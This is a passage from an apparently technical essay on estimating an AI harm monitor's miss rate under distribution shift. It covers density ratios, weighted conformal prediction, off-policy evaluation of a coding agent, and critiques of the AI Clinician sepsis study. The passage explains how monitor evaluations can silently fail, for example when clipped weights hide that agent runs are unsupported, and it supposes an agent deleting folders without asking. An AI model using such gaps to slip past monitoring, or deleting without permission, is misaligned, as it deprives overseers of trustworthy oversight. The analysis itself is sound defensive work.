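For the Gaussians at D = 6, five intermediate distributions would divide the gap into six steps of D = 1. At each step, even the best classifier is right only 69% of the time, so there are many ambiguous cases for learning the ratio. Rhodes and colleagues create intermediate samples by blending a random case from each end of the gap. They either take a weighted sum of the two cases' values or combine some features of one with the remaining features of the other.

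In the example with one parameter, the chain of classifiers did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. It also gave accurate estimates at 80 nats in a problem with 320 dimensions. However, each classifier in the chain learns from a different pair of distributions, and the final calculation applies all of them to the same input. Rhodes and colleagues noted this mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments.

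Three years later, all three of them joined Srivastava, Han and colleagues in a paper arguing that it could be harmful. In a chain between two narrow Gaussians, every classifier was accurate on the distributions it had learned from but inaccurate at the ends of the chain, where the company would need the ratio. Their alternative trains one classifier to distinguish P, Q and all the auxiliary distributions together, so that every comparison uses data from the whole range. They compared the methods on the Gaussian pairs described above:

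| True KL | Single classifier | Chain | Joint classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |

The joint classifier did much better, but these distributions suited it because its quadratic functions can represent the log ratio of two Gaussians exactly. It also performed well on several distributions that did not fit this form. But in another test, its estimate was about 120 when the true value was 100. Srivastava and colleagues offer no bound on its error and say the results depend heavily on the choice of auxiliary distributions.

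More recent work continues in the same direction. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026), for example, approximates a continuous path of intermediate distributions in a single step. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit that applies to any such method when estimating the average log density ratio over a population from N samples. Even if the analyst knows the ratio exactly at every point, a confidence interval that works for every such population must usually be at least 2S/N wide, where S is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. Amalanshu and colleagues call this bound weak, and it is small when N is large. But it shows that intermediate distributions can make training easier without removing the effect of the gap between the distributions when the analyst uses the estimated ratio.

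None of these methods can produce a density ratio where none exists. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) uses the separate term "support chasm" for distributions whose supports barely intersect. The method in *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) can perform poorly in such cases, and the paper recommends plotting the estimated log ratios, which become very large, positive or negative, when the supports overlap little.

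The company could make intermediate transcripts by joining the first half of a chat to the second half of an agent run. A chain of classifiers would then return a finite weight for every chat, although the correct weight is zero. Nobody would have labelled the joined transcripts for harm, and the company would still have no information about how often the monitor misses harm in agent runs.

### Checking whether the separating feature matters

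Sometimes a feature unrelated to the loss separates two datasets. A shorter description of each transcript, s, can omit this feature. If the average loss for a given s is the same under P and Q, the reweighting identity holds with s in place of x, so only the distributions of s have to overlap.

In the earlier timestamp example, the dates alone separated March's chats from April's. Suppose the company also started selling the assistant to programmers in April. If it removes the timestamps and records only whether a chat contains code, the best possible balanced accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. The weights are 1/3 for chats without code and 7 for chats with code, and the estimated miss rate is 1.6%.

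This estimate is correct if each type of chat has the same miss rate in April as in March. The company can check part of that assumption by changing the dates on its March chats and running the monitor again to see whether the date affects its flags. This test would not reveal whether users found a new way to disguise harmful requests in April.

Now suppose the company also leaves out whether a chat contains code. All the chats then have the same description, so the classifier does no better than chance, every weight is 1 and the ESS is 10,000. These diagnostics look excellent, but the estimated miss rate is 0.4% when the true rate is 1.6%. Leaving out the code feature mattered because the monitor misses harm much more often in chats with code.

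In this case, comparing the miss rates for labeled March chats with and without code would have exposed the mistake. The company could also compare early March with late March to see whether the date seems to matter. It cannot check the effect of executed commands this way, because no calibration chat contains any.

Whether a feature is relevant also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used their test to judge images from generative models and found that it distinguished real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the generated ones looked. The generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns. Lopez-Paz and Oquab then described all the images using a neural network trained on natural photographs, and the new test results helped them rank the generators. Ignoring the patterns was reasonable for judging how natural an image looks, but it would be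 a serious mistake in a system for detecting fakes.

### Tests for harmful shift

A company may care more about whether its monitor now performs worse than about whether its data have changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that detecting a shift does not show how it affects a model. They recreate the observed changes in older labelled data, treating changes in the population separately from faults in the data pipeline. In experiments with simulated faults, this separation generally improved their estimates of current performance. To test its monitor this way, the company could increase the share of labelled chats that contain code, or cut off the ends of transcripts as a faulty log would, but it could not turn labelled chats into labelled agent runs.

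Without deployment labels, no test can reliably detect harmful shift in every case. The harmless and harmful worlds described earlier produce the same unlabelled transcripts, so any test that uses only those transcripts and the old labels raises an alarm equally often in both. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate in the harmless world has only a 5% chance of detecting the problem in the harmful one. Tests for harmful shift need either assumptions about how errors carry over or some new labels.

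Detectron, a method by Ginsberg and colleagues (2023), trains additional classifiers to agree with the original model on familiar data but disagree with it on the new cases. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends it for samples of fewer than 100 cases. The easier it is to train such classifiers, the less the familiar data determine the answers on the new cases. If chats and agent runs are fully separated, a flexible classifier can recognise the runs and reverse the monitor's answer on them. An alarm would then mean that the chats do not determine the correct answers for the runs, but the monitor could still be right about every run.

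*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises earlier methods, including disagreement-based ones, for not guaranteeing against false alarms when a shift is harmless. It proposes D3M, also based on disagreement, which provably detects deterioration from a finite sample only under certain assumptions about how the distribution changes.

Other methods monitor estimated errors or accumulate evidence over time. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues (2024) that trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors and uses those estimates in place of labels. If this method were applied to the monitor, the second model would learn from the 40 misses in the calibration chats. It might predict a 2.2% miss rate for agent runs because they contain code, but it would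 have no evidence about the effect of executing that code. The same paper describes a method by Prinster and colleagues (2025) that adapts to mild covariate shifts, raises an alarm for harmful shifts, and diagnoses those as concept shift or extreme covariate shift.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead combines a few true labels from deployment with many labels generated by a model. As a simplified example, suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 agent runs and finds that the monitor missed harm in 3% of them. People then label a random 200 of these runs and find misses in 5%, while the judge found misses in 3.5% of the same 200. Adding the difference of 1.5 percentage points to the judge's original 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%.

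Zhang and colleagues' method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current risk exceeds an upper bound on the original risk by more than a chosen tolerance. It controls the false-alarm rate in finite samples without assuming that the model's labels are accurate. But the lack of an alarm does not show that the monitor is safe. With only five human-labelled agent runs, the lower bound would probably stay close to zero even if the monitor missed harm in a fifth of them.

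## Weighted conformal prediction when the weights grow large

Density ratios can also adjust the prediction sets that conformal prediction produces. In this weighted version, a new case that is very rare in the calibration data gets a set containing every possible outcome, which is correct but useless. If an analyst clips the weights, the same case may get a small, normal-looking set even though the calibration data contain nothing like it.

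### The weighted quantile

Ordinary split conformal prediction relies on the new score being equally likely to take any rank among all the scores. A shift breaks this symmetry, but the weights can account for the change. Suppose we mix n calibration cases with one deployment case and hide which is which. The chance that a particular case came from deployment is proportional to its density under Q times the densities of all the others under P, and therefore to its own weight.

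Tibshirani and colleagues use these chances in place of equal ones. For a new input x, calibration score i receives the share

wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w(x)).

The method assigns the new case's share, w(x) divided by the same total, to a score of infinity, because the case's true score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative share reaches 1 − α, and the prediction set contains every outcome with a score at or below the threshold.

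Weighted conformal prediction guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α if covariate shift and overlap hold and the weights are exact up to a common factor, which cancels. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, it has no useful general upper limit on coverage, because a single heavily weighted score can push the threshold far higher than necessary.

The nine transcripts from the earlier example had scores from 0.02 to 0.85 and a threshold of 0.60 for 80% coverage. Suppose the company starts selling to programmers, and only the transcript with the score of 0.85 contains code. Its weight is 7, and the other eight have weights of 1/3 each. For a new conversation without code, which also has a weight of 1/3, the total weight is 10. The scores up to 0.60 hold only 27% of that total, so the threshold rises to 0.85. For a new conversation with code, the total is 16.7, and the new conversation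 itself accounts for 42% of it. The nine calibration scores account for the other 58%, short of the 80% required, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set includes both labels.

### Why the aerofoil experiment went well

In the aerofoil experiment described earlier, exact weights raised coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%. Weights estimated with logistic regression or random forests did just as well on average, both reaching 91.0%.

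Coverage varied more across random splits with weighting than it had without a shift. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data, using only as many calibration cases as the weighted sample's effective sample size (ESS). Coverage then varied by almost the same amount, so the smaller ESS explained the extra variation.

However, the conditions were favourable. There were only five inputs, and the shift acted on two of them. The researchers created the shift by resampling the original measurements, which guaranteed overlap. The log weight was a linear function of the inputs, as logistic regression assumes. Random forests do not assume this form, and their intervals varied more in length and were sometimes much longer. In about 2% of cases they gave a probability of exactly 1 that an input came from the shifted data, which implies an infinite weight,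 so the researchers clipped the random forests' probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

### Sets that contain every outcome

The set contains everything when the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α, which happens when

w(x) > (w₁ + … + wₙ) · α/(1 − α).

At α = 0.1, a case gets an infinite threshold if its weight exceeds a ninth of the total calibration weight. For 10,000 calibration chats with an average weight of 1, that limit is about 1,111. In the Gaussian example, about a fifth of deployment cases exceed this limit at D = 3, and more than 96% do at D = 6.

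The limit is much lower if the company wants 90% coverage for harmful transcripts. It then has to calibrate on harmful transcripts alone, and only about 200 of the 10,000 chats are harmful. If their weights average 1, a weight above 22 makes the set useless.

Agent runs have no finite weight, so the theorem does not cover them. The natural convention is to treat their weight as infinite and put both labels in the set, so that it always contains the correct one. In the mixed deployment where 20% of transcripts are agent runs, the company could then truthfully report average coverage of at least 90%, even though the sets for agent runs would not distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones. The company should therefore also report how many deployment cases get both labels and have a plan for them, such as human review.

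A better rule would not solve this problem. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) assumes known weights and finds the rule with the smallest average set size among all rules that are valid under a weighted form of exchangeability. The rule uses a random number to make average coverage exactly 1 − α. When the new case's weight is much larger than the calibration weights, the rule still has this coverage, but the set depends almost entirely on the random number. With α = 0.1, the set contains every possible outcome about 90% of the time and is empty otherwise.

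### How clipping hides full separation

An infinite threshold is a useful warning, but clipping can remove it. Suppose deployment consists only of agent runs and a classifier separates them perfectly from chats. Clip its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, as Tibshirani and colleagues did. Every chat now has a weight of 0.01/0.99 and every agent run has a weight of 0.99/0.01, which is 99², or 9,801, times as large. With n chats, a new run's share of the total weight is

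9,801/(n + 9,801).

For 90% coverage, the threshold is infinite if this share exceeds 10%, which happens with fewer than about 88,200 chats. With more chats, the threshold is finite, falling to roughly the 98.8th percentile of the chat scores at 100,000 chats and the 90.9th at a million. The method gradually approaches ordinary conformal prediction for chats. The extra chats provide no information about agent runs, on which the true coverage could be 0%.

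The number of chats at which the warning disappears depends on the clipping range:

| Range of clipped probabilities | Weight of a run relative to a chat | Chats needed for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 99.9% | 998,001 | about 9 million |
| 1% to 99% | 9,801 | about 88,200 |
| 5% to 95% | 361 | about 3,250 |
| 10% to 90% | 81 | about 730 |

With 10,000 chats, the company would get useless sets from the first two ranges and normal-looking sets from the other two. An analyst who thought the sets were too large could narrow the range until the sets shrank, and might call this stabilising the weights.

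Tibshirani and colleagues clipped probabilities for numerical reasons, on overlapping data. To check whether its situation differs, the company can count how many deployment cases have a probability at the upper limit. If most do, the limit is determining their weights, and the company should not trust a finite threshold.

### Coverage from one calibration sample

Even with exact weights, the 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples, and the company draws only one. When the samples are large and there is no shift, about half of them give coverage below the target.

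Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, calculates how far above its original coverage target the company should aim so that most calibration samples give at least the original target coverage. The calculation requires knowing the weights and their maximum. In the programmers' example, with 10,000 chats and weights of 1/3 and 7, aiming for about 92% ensures that at least 95% of calibration samples give coverage of 90% or more.

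The main part of this margin depends on the χ² divergence and on the average weight over the most heavily weighted fraction α of the deployment distribution. This average can be much smaller than the largest weight. Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and about 1% of deployment. Its weight is about 21, but the average weight among the top 5% of deployment is 5.2. The effective size of the calibration sample is then about a fifth of its actual size, whereas a bound based on the largest weight would put it at about a twenty-first.

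If the margin reaches α, the target reaches 100% and the set contains everything again. Better methods can reduce the margin only so far. Pournaderi proves that for any rule with a single threshold, some distribution of scores makes coverage miss the target by an amount proportional to

√((1 + χ²) · α(1 − α)/n).

With 10,000 chats and α = 0.1, this expression is 0.3 percentage points without a shift, 0.7 for the programmers and 27 for the Gaussians at D = 3. (The proof multiplies it by a constant of about 0.18, and it requires bounded weights, which the Gaussians do not have.)

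*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* shows that the error in the weighted score distribution shrinks at the usual rate only if χ² is finite. Otherwise it can shrink much more slowly. For example, if the probability of a weight above t falls like t^(−1.5), halving the error can take about eight times as much data, rather than four times as much.

Estimating the weights adds another error, which Pournaderi calls Δ. It is the largest difference between the true cumulative distribution of deployment scores and the one that the reweighted calibration data represent. Errors in the weights that are unrelated to the scores do not contribute to Δ, so a classifier can misjudge the effect of a timestamp without harming coverage. But the company cannot determine Δ from the labelled data and the estimated weights, because both would look the same if the weights were exactly right. If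 the company can put reliable lower and upper limits on every weight, a more cautious version of the method keeps the exact guarantee. When the lower limits for all the chats are zero, that version correctly returns every outcome.

### Clipping with a higher target

Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, try to keep the stability of clipping while correcting its bias. They fit the weight function with a cap rather than clipping it afterwards. They then estimate the share of the deployment distribution that the cap removes, which is one minus the average capped weight, and add it to the target coverage, with a small allowance for estimation error.

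Capping the weights works well when extreme weights account for little of the deployment distribution. In one of their examples, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the weight is 1/(2√x). The variance of the weights is infinite, but a cap of 25 removes only 1% of deployment, so a 90% target rises to about 91%. For the Gaussians at D = 3, the cap has to be about 1,900, because any lower cap removes more than 10% of deployment and pushes the corrected target above 100%. The calibration sample that Wang and Goel's theorem requires grows with the square of the cap, so a cap that high is impractical.

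One test of the method used photographs from wildlife cameras, with 182 species and a target coverage of 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the target at new camera locations. Weighted conformal prediction met it on average with or without the cap, but the cap made coverage vary less between trials. Coverage stayed near 80% with small caps and fell well below it with caps of 40 and 80.

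The guarantee assumes that the family of weight functions includes the true one, or something close to it, and Wang and Goel have no way to estimate the error if it does not. If runs and chats are fully separated, a flexible family would fit a weight of zero to every chat, so the removed share would be 100% and the set would correctly contain everything, provided nobody rescales the weights to average 1. A family too simple to distinguish runs from chats could instead give every transcript a weight near 1, and the correction would be close to zero.

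### Leaving out part of deployment

Another option is to make predictions only where there are some calibration data. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching, which chooses bounded weights so that the weighted calibration data match the deployment data on a broad class of averages. A selective version also chooses which deployment cases to keep, and its coverage guarantee applies only to those.

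They tested this on five datasets of molecules, using the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of each dataset as deployment. They measured the average gap between actual and target coverage, for targets from 50% to 90%:

| Dataset | Ordinary conformal | Kernel matching | Selective kernel matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV inhibition | 18.5 points | 8.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 42.4 points | 31.9 points | 21.3 points |

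Selection helped a lot on the first dataset but left a large error on the second. It also excluded half the molecules, and some of the improvement may have come from leaving out difficult ones.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues decided in advance to keep half of the cases. The same setting would keep half of the agent runs even if they did not overlap with the chats at all, so selection does not show that a run has support. The company would have to check how well the weighted chats match the selected runs. The error bound includes a term for this mismatch, but it assumes that the scores depend smoothly on the inputs. Even with a perfect match, the bound would need an ESS of about 3,900 to guarantee coverage within 10 percentage points of the target at 95% confidence.

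### Removing the new case's weight

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate weights from prompt embeddings, which are lists of typically 384 to 1,024 numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. A new prompt can still have such a large weight that the threshold becomes infinite and the prediction set contains every answer. To avoid this, they replace the new prompt's weight with a constant, by default the largest weight in the calibration data. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, they report more reliable coverage under a shift than ordinary conformal prediction gives.

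This makes the sets more informative when the domains are related, but it removes the warning when they are unrelated. If clipping has given every chat the same weight, the constant also equals that weight, and the method becomes ordinary conformal prediction. The company would then apply its chat threshold to agent runs even if it had only 100 chats. Under the original method with the same clipped weights, it would need about 88,200.

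### Assuming a limit on the shift

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) avoid estimating weights. They assume that the deployment score distribution is within a chosen distance of the calibration score distribution, measured by an f-divergence such as KL or χ², and find a threshold that works for every distribution within that distance. This approach does not require covariate shift, so it also allows the relation between inputs and outcomes to change.

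If the χ² divergence is at most ρ, a threshold that covers a share β of calibration cases covers at least

β − √(ρβ(1 − β))

of deployment cases, or 0% if this is negative. For 90% coverage in deployment, the threshold has to be at the 96.1th percentile of the calibration scores when ρ is 0.1, and at the 99.8th when ρ is 4, as for the programmers. When ρ is 8,100, as for the Gaussians at D = 3, it has to exceed all but about one in 800,000 calibration scores. A company with 10,000 chats would have to include every outcome.

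The difficulty is choosing ρ. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the calibration data for regions of inputs with poor coverage and making ρ large enough to protect them, a procedure they describe as heuristic. This search could reveal that the monitor does worse on chats with code, but not how much worse it might do on agent runs.

A bound based on TV needs no assumption about the kind of shift. Wang and Goel note that the average coverage of ordinary conformal prediction falls below its target by at most the TV between P and Q. With a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage is 52% for the Gaussians at D = 1, 3% at D = 3, and zero under full separation.

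*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version that lets the analyst give less weight to calibration cases that seem less relevant, as long as the weights do not depend on the data. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction stayed far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted method's coverage remained close to it. Giving more weight to recent cases suits gradual drift, where last week's data resemble this week's, but it would not help a company whose monitor moved from chats to agent runs overnight.

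### When the scores overlap but the inputs do not

The TV bound is so weak under full separation because it counts every difference between the transcripts, including differences that do not affect the monitor's errors. Barber and colleagues prove a stronger bound that compares only the scores. A score reduces a transcript and its label to one number, so the scores can have similar distributions even when the transcripts have nothing in common. If the probabilities the monitor gave to the correct label had the same distribution on agent runs as on chats, coverage on agent runs would be 90% even though q is 1.

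Other distance measures can be even less strict. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and is often much smaller than the total variation (TV) distance. The paper gives an example in which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can support a 90% guarantee but TV cannot.

The company cannot measure any of these distances between true scores on unlabelled runs, because each score depends on the true label. If the monitor gives a run a 10% probability of being harmful, the run's score is 0.10 if it is harmless and 0.90 if it is harmful. Suppose a threshold of 0.60 gives both labels to 5% of agent runs and one label to the other 95%. Coverage could then be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how often the single label is correct.

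Comparing the monitor's probabilities on chats and runs would reveal some problems, such as a sudden rise in uncertain cases. But similar probabilities would not rule out other problems, since a monitor can be just as confident when it is wrong. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) replaces total variation distance with transport distances that are easier to estimate from unlabelled data, but any such estimate still requires an assumption linking the unlabelled transcripts to their outcomes.

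With enough labelled agent runs, the company could compare the two score distributions, but it could also measure coverage on those runs directly and would not need the bound. Adaptive conformal inference also needs labels from deployment, because it adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive.

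## Off-policy evaluation when the new policy leaves the logged actions

In the examples so far, the company had to cope with whatever cases arrived, but when it updates its own system, it chooses the change. Suppose the coding agent has been working for some months, and people have labelled 10,000 of its decisions by whether they did harm that the monitor missed. The company has now built a new version. Off-policy evaluation uses the old version's records to estimate, before release, how often the new version would do such harm.

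A policy assigns a probability to each action in each context. For the agent, the context is everything it has seen so far, and the action is its next command. The logging policy, π₀, produced the records, and the target policy, π, is the one the company wants to evaluate. A policy's value is its expected reward. If the reward is the negative of the loss, the value is the negative of the risk, so the same methods estimate both.

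### One decision and many

The inverse propensity score (IPS) estimator weights each logged loss by how much more likely the target policy is to take the logged action:

estimated risk = (1/n) · Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · Lᵢ.

The denominator is the propensity, the probability that the logging policy chose that action. Suppose in some context the old version asked for permission 80% of the time and went ahead 20% of the time, while the new version would ask 40% of the time and go ahead 60% of the time. Each logged case of going ahead gets a weight of 3, and each logged request a weight of 0.5.

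An agent makes many decisions in one run, so the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps:

w = [π(a₁|x₁)/π₀(a₁|x₁)] × … × [π(a_T|x_T)/π₀(a_T|x_T)].

Suppose the logging policy chose among four actions with equal probability at every step, and the target policy always takes one particular action. A logged step matches the target a quarter of the time, and a matching step has a weight of 4. A ten-step run matches throughout with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, and its weight is then 1,048,576. Every other run has a weight of 0. With 10,000 logged runs, there is a 99% chance that none matches, which makes the estimated risk 0%. If one matches and ended in harm, the estimate is about 10,500%.

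Small differences also build up over a series of decisions. Suppose the old version chose between two options equally often, and the new version chooses one of them 66% of the time. For a single decision, the limiting effective sample size (ESS) is 91% of the sample. For a run of 100 such decisions, it is about 1/17,000 of the sample.

### What the logs show about missing actions

With shifted inputs, the company had to train a classifier to estimate the weights, but here it can often calculate them. The probability of a run depends on the agent's choices and on how users and computers respond. The responses follow the same rules under both policies, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that the world's response to an agent's action is unknown, but the probabilities each candidate policy gives to actions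 are known exactly.

The recorded probabilities still have to be accurate, and they were not in Landesberg and Narayan's test with a cloned language model. When people made the logged decisions, the analyst has to estimate the propensities.

Known weights can also reveal missing support, because their expected average is 1 minus the unsupported mass, q. When the policy changes, q is the target policy's probability of taking actions that the logging policy never takes. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls this the support divergence. Suppose the old version followed a fixed rule never to delete a folder without asking, and the new version does so in 5% of its decisions. The average weight will be about 0.95. The company can calculate this average without labels or a copy of the old version, provided the log recorded the propensities.

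But the estimate may be noisy. If the smallest propensity is 1%, Sachdeva and colleagues' cautious bound requires about 1.8 million logged decisions to estimate the missing share to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The problem is worse for long runs, as in the ten-step example, where the average weight is usually 0 even though the log could have contained every action the target takes. A company that has kept the old version can avoid this problem by adding up, in each context, the new version's probability on actions to which the old version gives zero probability.

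### The bias from unsupported actions

Write r(x, a) for the average loss when the agent takes action a in context x. The reweighting identity covers only actions with π₀(a|x) above zero, so the IPS estimate leaves out the rest and is too low by

Σ π(a|x) · r(x, a), summed over actions with π₀(a|x) = 0 and averaged over contexts.

If 30% of the new version's unasked deletions do harm that the monitor misses, the estimate leaves out 5% × 30%, or 1.5 percentage points.

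In effect, IPS gives every unsupported action a reward of zero. This is pessimistic if zero is the worst possible reward and optimistic if zero is the best, as when the company counts losses. Sachdeva and colleagues trained policies on the same data, first with rewards between 0 and 1, then with rewards between −1 and 0. IPS did much worse with the second range, although the problem was otherwise the same.

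The bias is more dangerous when the company uses the estimates to choose a policy. Suppose one policy does harm 10% of the time and another does harm 70% of the time, but 60 of those 70 percentage points come from actions missing from the log. IPS estimates 10% for both, even with unlimited data, so a training procedure that minimises estimated risk could pick either.

Actions missing from the log are also likely to be worse than average. Sachdeva and colleagues expect a logging policy to avoid low-reward actions, since this spares users. Tamano (2025) adds in *DOLCE* that many logging policies follow hard safety rules, such as clinical guidelines that exclude a treatment for certain patients. The old agent presumably had its rule about deletions because unrequested deletions are dangerous.

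### Remedies and their assumptions

Many estimators improve on IPS but still need the log to support the target policy's actions. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) lists five of them. Methods that drop this requirement need another source of information about unsupported actions.

A doubly robust estimator uses a model, m(x, a), that predicts the loss:

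estimated risk = (1/n) · Σ [wᵢ · (Lᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) + Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) · m(xᵢ, a)].

The last term is the model's prediction for the target policy, and the weighted term uses logged losses to correct the model's errors. With full support, the estimate is right on average if either the weights or the model is right. But an unsupported action has no logged losses to correct the prediction, so its estimated risk depends on the model alone. Suppose the model was trained on deletions that users had approved, of which 2% did harm, and it also predicts 2% for deletions that users didn't ask for. Those unasked deletions then add 0.1 percentage points to the estimated risk, when their true contribution is 1.5 points.

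Sachdeva and colleagues compared this approach with banning unsupported actions and with considering only policies that rarely take them. On an image-classification dataset and a credit-card dataset, banning actions did poorly, perhaps because it often ruled out the best ones. Doubly robust estimation and limiting the policies both did well. Giving the reward model fewer input features made the doubly robust results substantially worse, but it did not change the results of limiting the policies, which requires no reward model.

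For long runs, analysts can replace the product of weights with marginalised state weights. These compare how often the two policies reach a given state, then multiply by the ratio for a single action:

w = [d(s)/d₀(s)] × [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)].

Here d(s) and d₀(s) are the probabilities of being in state s at that step under the target and logging policies. In the ten-step example, suppose the loss at each step depends only on the current and previous actions, so the state is the previous action. The target policy is always in a state that the logging policy reaches a quarter of the time, so a matching step has weight 4 × 4 = 16, instead of a million for a matching run.

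How much this method shrinks the weights depends on how much of the past the state can safely leave out. If a command is dangerous because of something the agent did eight steps earlier, the state has to include that step, and the weights grow again. If the state is the entire transcript, the weight is the original product. If the new version logs in as an administrator and the old one never did, computing the weight requires dividing by zero.

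Action embeddings describe actions by a few features, so the log can be used to evaluate an action it does not contain. For example, the old version may never have used a particular deletion command but may have used others that do the same thing. The weights then compare how often each policy chooses an action with those features. This is valid if the loss depends on the action only through the features. Features that record deletions but omit whether the agent asked first would restore overlap, but they would also apply the 2% harm rate for approved deletions to deletions made without asking.

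Tamano's method instead uses an earlier, coarser context. Suppose the old agent never deleted folders that had no backup, while the new version sometimes does. An hour earlier, it may not have been clear whether there would be a backup. Given only that earlier context, the old agent had some chance of deleting the folder, so the weight is finite. Tamano proves that the estimate is right on average if, for a given earlier context and action, the model used to predict the reward has the same error in every current context. In his experiments, the method had much less bias than standard methods when many cases lacked support. In this example, the model must be equally wrong about deletions with and without a backup. The company cannot check this from its log, which contains no deletions without a backup.

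Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call this kind of extrapolation a strong and unverifiable assumption. They separate the part of a policy's value that the log determines from the part it does not, and report an interval for the total.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described a system that learned from hospital records to recommend doses, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and had the system choose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. They assigned a reward of 100 to survival and −100 to death.

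The researchers trained 500 versions of the AI policy on intensive-care records from one hospital and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. They then evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals, using self-normalised importance weights. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones also had the lowest mortality. The researchers concluded that the value of the AI's treatments was on average reliably higher than that of the clinicians, but said the system would need clinical trials.

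Earlier that year, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had shown how easily such estimates can mislead. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. Its figures are for a sepsis policy the team trained itself, not for the AI Clinician, but the set-up was very similar and the records came from the same hospital database.

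The test set had 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received exactly the treatments the learned policy recommended, so the other 99% had a weight of zero. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, because doctors' choices vary and a single deviation gives a patient a weight of zero.

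Gottesman and colleagues found other warning signs:

- Estimates without self-normalisation were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.
- One self-normalised method ranked a policy of never treating anybody above all the others. The only patients who match that policy are those whose doctors gave them neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.
- A model-based estimate gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although a value of 50 already corresponded to no deaths at all with stays of normal length. The doubly robust estimate inherited some of this optimism.
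- Learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm preferred an option with hardly any records.

They also criticised the argument that a policy must be good if patients treated in line with it survive more often. When they plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses, mortality was lowest where the two agreed. But random recommendations and a no-treatment policy produced similar curves. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small, so patients far from the recommendation were usually the sickest. The AI Clinician paper had relied partly on a comparison of this kind.

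Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019, reporting that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the estimate for such a policy uses only the healthiest patients, so it is not comparable with the others. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI policy's score, because the AI policy recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

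The reply gave some evidence that the recommended actions had support in the data. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time, and the system could not recommend actions that doctors almost never took. Simulated patients treated according to the doctors' policy had a mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual mortality of 22.5%.

However, these checks do not address the main problem. The simulation tested the model on the doctors' policy, which had plenty of data. Support at each step does not mean that many patients' treatment matched the recommendations over a whole course, which averaged about 14 steps. If doctors had followed the recommendations half the time, independently at each step, about five of the 79,073 patients would have matched throughout. Agreement at one step is not independent of agreement at the others, so the real number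 could be much higher. Still, the number of patients with substantial weight in the estimate would have been more informative than the 5% figure. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that where the two policies differ, "little inference can be drawn", and that the system was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

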